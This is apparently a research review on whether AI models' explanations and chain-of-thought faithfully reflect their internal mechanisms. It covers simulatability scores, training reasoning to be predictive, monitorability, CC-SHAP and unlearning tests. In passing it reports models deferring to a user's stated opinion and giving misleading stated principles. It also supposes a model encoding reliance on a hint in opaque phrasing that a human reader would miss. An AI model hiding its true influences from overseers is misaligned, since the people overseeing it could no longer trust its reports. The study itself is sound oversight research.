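The choice of inputs limits how much of the mechanism a behavioural test can reveal. If a model uses both recall and computation to answer a sum, the explanation "I worked it out" omits recall. To expose that omission, the tester needs a sum that the model remembers but can't compute. A familiar sum in unusual notation might work, if the notation still triggers recall but the computing pathway can't process it. Without such an input, the tester has to ablate the computing pathway, so the test is no longer purely behavioural.

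Even four correct predictions don't show whether computing contributed to the answer 75. Every entry in the table would be the same if computing were only a backup that took no part in producing it.

### How much an explanation improves predictions

An observer may predict a model well without any explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measure how much an explanation adds. Their score is the normalised simulatability gain, or NSG:

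NSG = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If an explanation raises an observer's accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 6 of the 20 points of error, so the NSG is 30%. A score of 100% means perfect prediction, and a negative score means the explanation made predictions worse.

The score gives partial explanations less credit than raw accuracy does. An observer with no explanation could predict that the model will always answer correctly, and would be right for three of the four kinds of sum. "I remembered it" also leads to three correct predictions, so its NSG is 0, although it correctly names a pathway that produced the answer. "Either was enough" has an NSG of 1. If the test contains only familiar sums, the observer is already right every time without an explanation, and the formula divides 0 by 0.

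Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They used two-choice questions from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. In the heart disease task, a model read a description of a patient, said whether the patient had the disease and explained its answer. Five language models, acting as observers, then each predicted what the tested model would say about a second patient, once with the explanation and once without it.

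The second patient was normally a real entry from the same dataset that differed from the first in at most two features. Mayne and colleagues used 1,000 such pairs from each dataset. They preferred real entries because edits written for a test can produce medically inconsistent patients, and because a question too far from the original tests something other than the explanation. In an example they borrow, a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. An observer can't predict from that explanation alone whether the model would answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because that also depends on what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

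Explanations helped observers predict each of the 18 models, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, for an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%. Average NSG across models was lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6.0%, and highest for a diabetes dataset, at 42.8%. Some combinations of model and dataset showed no reliable gain. Larger Qwen 3 models gave more helpful explanations than smaller ones, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among the proprietary models.

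Part of the remaining error arises because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated how much by asking two models each question repeatedly. An observer who always predicted the model's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual scores were 35.6% and 34.9%, so inconsistency accounts for only part of the shortfall.

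They call an explanation highly misleading when it leads all five observers to the wrong prediction. Across the ten models with listed results, this happened in 5.8% (Gemini 3 Flash) to 15.1% (Qwen 3 0.6B) of cases. In the income task, changes in a person's education or occupation were linked to more of these failures, while changes in sex, race or age made little difference. This suggests that the models were often failing to describe complicated criteria rather than hiding a social bias.

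One misleading explanation seems to come from a case where two considerations supported the same answer. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were reversed, it made the car swerve into the men. A preference for saving the women would explain both choices, while the stated principle explains only the first.

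The reversed dilemma was a good test because it set the two considerations against each other, but it does not show whether the preference for inaction played any part in the original choice. That preference might have had some influence in both cases and been outweighed in the reversed one. A dilemma with two men on each side could test the preference separately, but even if it affected that choice, it may not have affected the original one.

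### Explanations from another model

Predictive gain can also come from information that isn't specific to the model's own mechanism. For instance, a sensible account of heart disease might help an observer predict any competent model's answers. Mayne and colleagues checked for this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

Models' own explanations were consistently better than substitutes, but not by much. For GPT-5 models, the NSG was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with substitutes. For Gemma 3, it was 35.0% and 33.2%. Across the five families, substitutes provided roughly 88% to 95% of the gain from models' own explanations.

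Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. That is reasonable, especially since the Gemma models don't write hidden reasoning that could have given them an advantage. But outside models, which had no access to the tested model's pathways, gave explanations that were almost as useful. Most of the gain therefore doesn't require a report on what happened inside the tested model. The models may use similar criteria, or observers may learn from the explanations what a plausible reason for the answer would be.

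### Training explanations to be predictive

If observers can score explanations by their predictive value, developers can also train models to improve that score. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this for reasoning that a model writes before its answer:

1. They ran the model on a question and on a related question.
2. They gave a second language model the original question, reasoning and answer, and had it predict the answer to the related question.
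3. If the prediction was wrong, the original model rewrote its reasoning, in up to ten attempts, until the prediction came out right.
4. They trained the model towards reasoning that led to right predictions and away from reasoning that led to wrong ones.

Some of the question pairs resembled a hint test, in that the original prompt contained a cue, such as the user's opinion, and the related prompt did not. Good reasoning had to show when the cue had changed the answer, without implying an influence when there was none. Other pairs were more general. For instance, a related question might ask for the least of something rather than the most, or ask the same question about different objects.

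For the prompts with cues, Hase and Potts measured success by

√[detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate)]

An observer who always says the cue mattered scores 0, because the detection rate and the false-alarm rate are both 1. In the main result, training improved this score by 35 percentage points. On one set of logic questions, the observer went from detecting 12% of the cue's effects to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The improvement carried over to cues and datasets the model had not seen in training.

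On general question pairs, accuracy improved by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, observers who saw only the model's answers also improved, so the model had become more consistent and its reasoning was no more informative than before. Hase and Potts trained separately on the two kinds of pairs and saw no transfer between them. For cues that argued against an answer, the score rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues that argued for one.

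These limits matter for the behavioural standard because a model can learn to disclose the influences tested during training without becoming better at describing its decisions in general. Zaman and Srivastava raised a similar concern about training on artificial hints.

It is also unclear whether the training improves the model's report of an existing process or changes the process itself. For example, a woman asked whether it was unacceptable to eat her husband's doughnut and added that she thought it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed with her and didn't mention her opinion as a reason. After training, it reasoned that eating the doughnut was wrong, wrote that it would adjust its response to align with her perspective, and gave the same final answer as before. The new text is much better for predicting what the model would have said without her opinion. But the model may now defer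 to her by writing that it will adjust its response, whereas before it deferred through a pathway that bypassed the text.

Suppose a prompt leaks the answer 75, and the model also recalls it. Removing the leak doesn't change the answer, but an observer who reads "I used the leaked answer" in the model's reasoning will probably predict that it does. Training on this test would therefore discourage that statement, even if the leak contributed. It wouldn't discourage "The leaked answer agreed with what I remembered", because the observer can infer from it that the answer doesn't depend on the leak. When influences are redundant, a list of them can do badly on this test even though an account of how they combine does well.

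### Monitorability

A narrower behavioural standard, monitorability, requires only that a reader can use the written reasoning to detect a property of interest, such as whether the model is flattering the user or exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. Hase and Potts cite Guan and colleagues' *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) as part of this line of research, which they distinguish from the wider study of faithfulness.

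Reasoning can be monitorable without describing most of the computation. If an auditor only wants to know whether the model used a leaked answer, the text can omit the pathways for recall, rough size and last digit. It doesn't have to mention the leak explicitly either, as long as the auditor can reliably infer it from the text. But an accurate account of the most important pathway fails if the auditor can't detect the leak from it.

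Monitorability is useful for oversight because it focuses on the influences that someone has decided to look for. But a good score for one property is little evidence about another. It also shows only that the property can be detected in the cases tested, and if a leak never changes the answer, the tester may have no behaviour to use for labelling those cases.

### Self-consistency and CC-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that comparing outputs measures only self-consistency, an objection that still applies to predictive tests. They accept that self-consistency is necessary for a faithful explanation, but not sufficient. Inconsistency also does not prove that an answer and its explanation have separate origins, since a model could use the same parameters for both and still contradict itself.

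Their own measure, CC-SHAP, compares which words in the prompt influenced the answer with which words influenced the explanation. It begins by estimating a Shapley value φ(j) for each input word or part of a word, using random subsets of the input. It then converts these values into shares:

share of word j = φ(j) / (the sum of |φ(k)| over all input words k)

Because the denominator uses absolute values, words that lower the probability of the output keep a negative share. An explanation contains many tokens, so the method calculates the shares for each token and averages them. The final score is the cosine similarity between the list of shares for the answer and the list for the explanation. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means the two lists have the same proportions.

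Suppose a prompt contains 27, 48 and a hint. Their shares for the answer are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, but their shares for the explanation are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The score is

(0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0) / (√0.44 × √0.5) ≈ 0.43

The low score means the hint influenced the answer much more than it influenced the explanation. No one has to edit the prompt or decide whether the explanation mentions the hint to get this score. But a high score doesn't mean the explanation mentions the hint, because a hint can influence what a model writes without appearing in the text.

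CC-SHAP also can't distinguish between pathways that use the same input words. Recalling the answer and computing it both depend on 27 and 48, so the explanations "I remembered it" and "I worked it out" could receive the same score, whichever pathway produced the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank claim only that the measure is a step closer to the model's internals, and they still classify it as a test of self-consistency.

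"On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations" compared CC-SHAP with existing tests on 11 models and five tasks, using 100 examples per task. For one version of Llama 2 on a logic task, the share of explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. On the same task, GPT-2 failed every example when the tests cut off its reasoning, replaced it with dots or added mistakes to it, but passed every example when a test paraphrased the reasoning. Its answers stayed the same after all of these changes, which counted as unfaithful where the answer was supposed to change and as faithful where it was supposed to stay the same.

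These models are now several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the cause of the disagreement could still apply. A model that recalls a sum while also working it out in writing will probably keep its answer when someone deletes or paraphrases the reasoning. It would then fail the deletion test and pass the paraphrase test. Disagreement between the tests may therefore reflect redundant pathways as well as differences in the tests' quality.

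### Different mechanisms with the same behaviour

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's distinction between behavioural and explanatory faithfulness applies to recall and computing. They use David Marr's three levels for describing a machine: what it computes and why, the algorithm it uses, and the physical process that carries out the algorithm. Recall and computing both add 27 and 48, so they match at Marr's top level, but they use different algorithms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place explanatory faithfulness at the level of the algorithm, so an explanation that gives the right answers but the wrong steps is not explanatorily faithful.

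Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a scientific model that predicts a natural phenomenon need not work the way the phenomenon does. Their argument applies here only by analogy, because it compares a model with the world rather than an explanation with a model.

Behavioural tests can easily expose some mismatches. Oh and Jin describe networks that detected a respiratory infection in chest X-rays partly from markers showing the left or right side of the image. In the training data, the markers happened to differ between positive and negative images. At new hospitals, where the markers no longer differed in this way, the networks lost about half their performance.

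Other mismatches can survive any number of ordinary tests. Suppose that in every available population, sick patients are positioned differently from healthy ones. A network that relies on position will then make the same predictions as one that detects the disease. To tell the two apart, the tester needs a sick patient positioned like a healthy one. If no such patient turns up, someone has to create the case, for example by imaging every patient in the same position.

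For the explanations of 27 + 48, the equivalent of that patient is a sum the model has memorised but can't compute. Mayne and colleagues keep their inputs realistic by using real dataset entries, but such inputs may rarely separate two pathways that usually work together. Collecting more pairs won't help if they all have this limitation.

In Oh and Jin's last case, a model matches the phenomenon on every possible input but could still have a different internal structure, because many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Similarly, testing models on sums could not distinguish one that has stored every answer from one that computes them all correctly. Someone who guesses that a particular model computes its answers may be right, but perfect predictions would not justify the guess.

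The analogy is limited because scientists can't always intervene on a natural phenomenon, but researchers can ablate a pathway in a neural network if they have its weights. Ablation gives them evidence about the network's structure that no list of ordinary inputs and outputs contains.

An explanation can also contain enough information to make a prediction without describing anything correctly. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, discuss a method in which one model describes an internal activation in English and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Successful reconstruction shows that the text identifies the activation, but not that it correctly describes what the activation does. The training objective doesn't require the text to be readable either, so the method needs other constraints to keep it in ordinary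 English.

The same could happen to explanations trained to help an observer. If a model tended to write "after careful thought" whenever it had relied on a hint, an observer model might learn to predict the first model's behaviour from those words, but a human reader would not learn about the hint from them. This is a risk of the criterion, not a finding about Hase and Potts's method. Their observers did not train on such codes, and the examples in their paper are plain admissions of influence.

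Šekrst and Geld prefer tests that intervene inside the model, and describe an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and an internal feature for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The researchers still judged the explanation by whether it predicted behaviour, but they predicted behaviour after a change inside the network. Šekrst and Geld count it as a remaining weakness that the features came from a substitute model trained to imitate Claude.

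### Explanations for prediction and control

A pragmatist can reply that explanations are for prediction and control, so one that serves both well doesn't also need to match the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defends a version of this view. It treats an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the model, built to answer a chosen range of questions. On this view, whoever proposes an explanation should state those questions, what form the explanation may take and how its errors are measured.

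For many users, behavioural tests can replace matching the mechanism. A doctor who wants to know how a model would assess a slightly older patient needs a reliable prediction, and an account of attention heads would not help. Judging explanations by the predictions they support also shows why the same sentence can be a good explanation on one test and a bad one on another. For example, "I worked it out" is enough for someone who will only ask about new sums that the model can compute.

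But controlling a model requires more than predicting its answers on ordinary inputs. Suppose a developer wants to stop the model from giving 75 and believes the explanation "I remembered it". Deleting the stored fact won't work, because the model will still compute the answer. The developer could have predicted this from the explanation "Either was enough", but a test made up only of familiar sums would have given both explanations the same score. A pragmatist who cares about control therefore has a reason to test whether an explanation also predicts the effects of ablations.

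*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends interventions when a model has redundant pathways. If the questions include every relevant ablation, the behavioural standard comes close to the completeness criterion for circuits. But the tester then needs access to the network again and still has to rule out silent backup pathways.

### Do behavioural and internal tests agree?

If behavioural and internal tests usually gave the same result, the behavioural ones could serve as an easier substitute. The most direct evidence comes from *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which compares tests that change the written reasoning with a test that changes the model's parameters. None of these tests measures how well an observer predicts the model, so the results don't apply directly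 to scores such as the NSG.

The internal test is the unlearning test from Tutek and colleagues (2025), which Zaman and Srivastava also used. Reasoning passes if unlearning at least one of its steps changes the answer. Sun and colleagues add a graded score, the proportion of steps whose unlearning changes the answer. If two of five steps do this, the score is 0.4.

Sun and colleagues trained models to do better on one test and checked whether they also improved on others, rather than only comparing scores on fixed texts. They sampled several chains of thought per question, ranked them by the chosen test, and trained the model on the best one. In some runs they also trained it to avoid the worst. They used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions.

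Training on a test that changes the text improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 comparisons (83%). Training on the unlearning score improved the text-based scores in 47 of 55 (85%). Sun and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of test are positively linked, and that training on the unlearning score generalises more reliably. The results clearly support the first conclusion. Because the two percentages are so close, the second depends mainly on the size of the gains, which varied more between the text-based tests.

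The gains were also small. On one dataset, training on the test that replaces reasoning with dots raised the unlearning score by 0.040 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 83% of the gain from training on the unlearning score itself. Training on the test that inserts a mistake raised it by only 0.010.

Text-based tests agreed less well with one another. Among the four that alter the reasoning, training a model on one test improved its score on another in 96 of 144 comparisons (67%). Training on inserted mistakes worsened the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases, probably because the paraphrasing test rewards a model for keeping its answer, while the other three reward it for changing its answer. It is therefore hard to say whether behavioural tests agree with internal ones without specifying which behavioural test is meant.

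Sun and colleagues found very little overlap between the two kinds of test in which individual texts improved most. In Zaman and Srivastava's results, many texts failed a hint test but passed the unlearning test, which also suggests that average agreement is a poor guide to individual explanations.

Internal states can contain information about faithfulness that a reader of the text misses. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on how a model's activations changed across layers and during its reasoning. For Qwen3, the detector's balanced accuracy averaged 0.749 over five datasets, where guessing would score 0.5. A language model that read only the text averaged 0.575. These scores measure agreement with the labels in existing benchmarks, so they depend on the standard of faithfulness those benchmarks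 used. They also don't measure how well an observer would do by asking the model further questions.

Agreement between the two kinds of test would still not be proof that either is right about redundant pathways. Unlearning a step has the same weakness as deleting it: if the model also recalls the answer, and recall survives, neither change has any effect. (The sum itself is a poor candidate for unlearning, because Sun and colleagues warn that the method works unreliably on numbers and operators, which a model uses in many unrelated calculations.)
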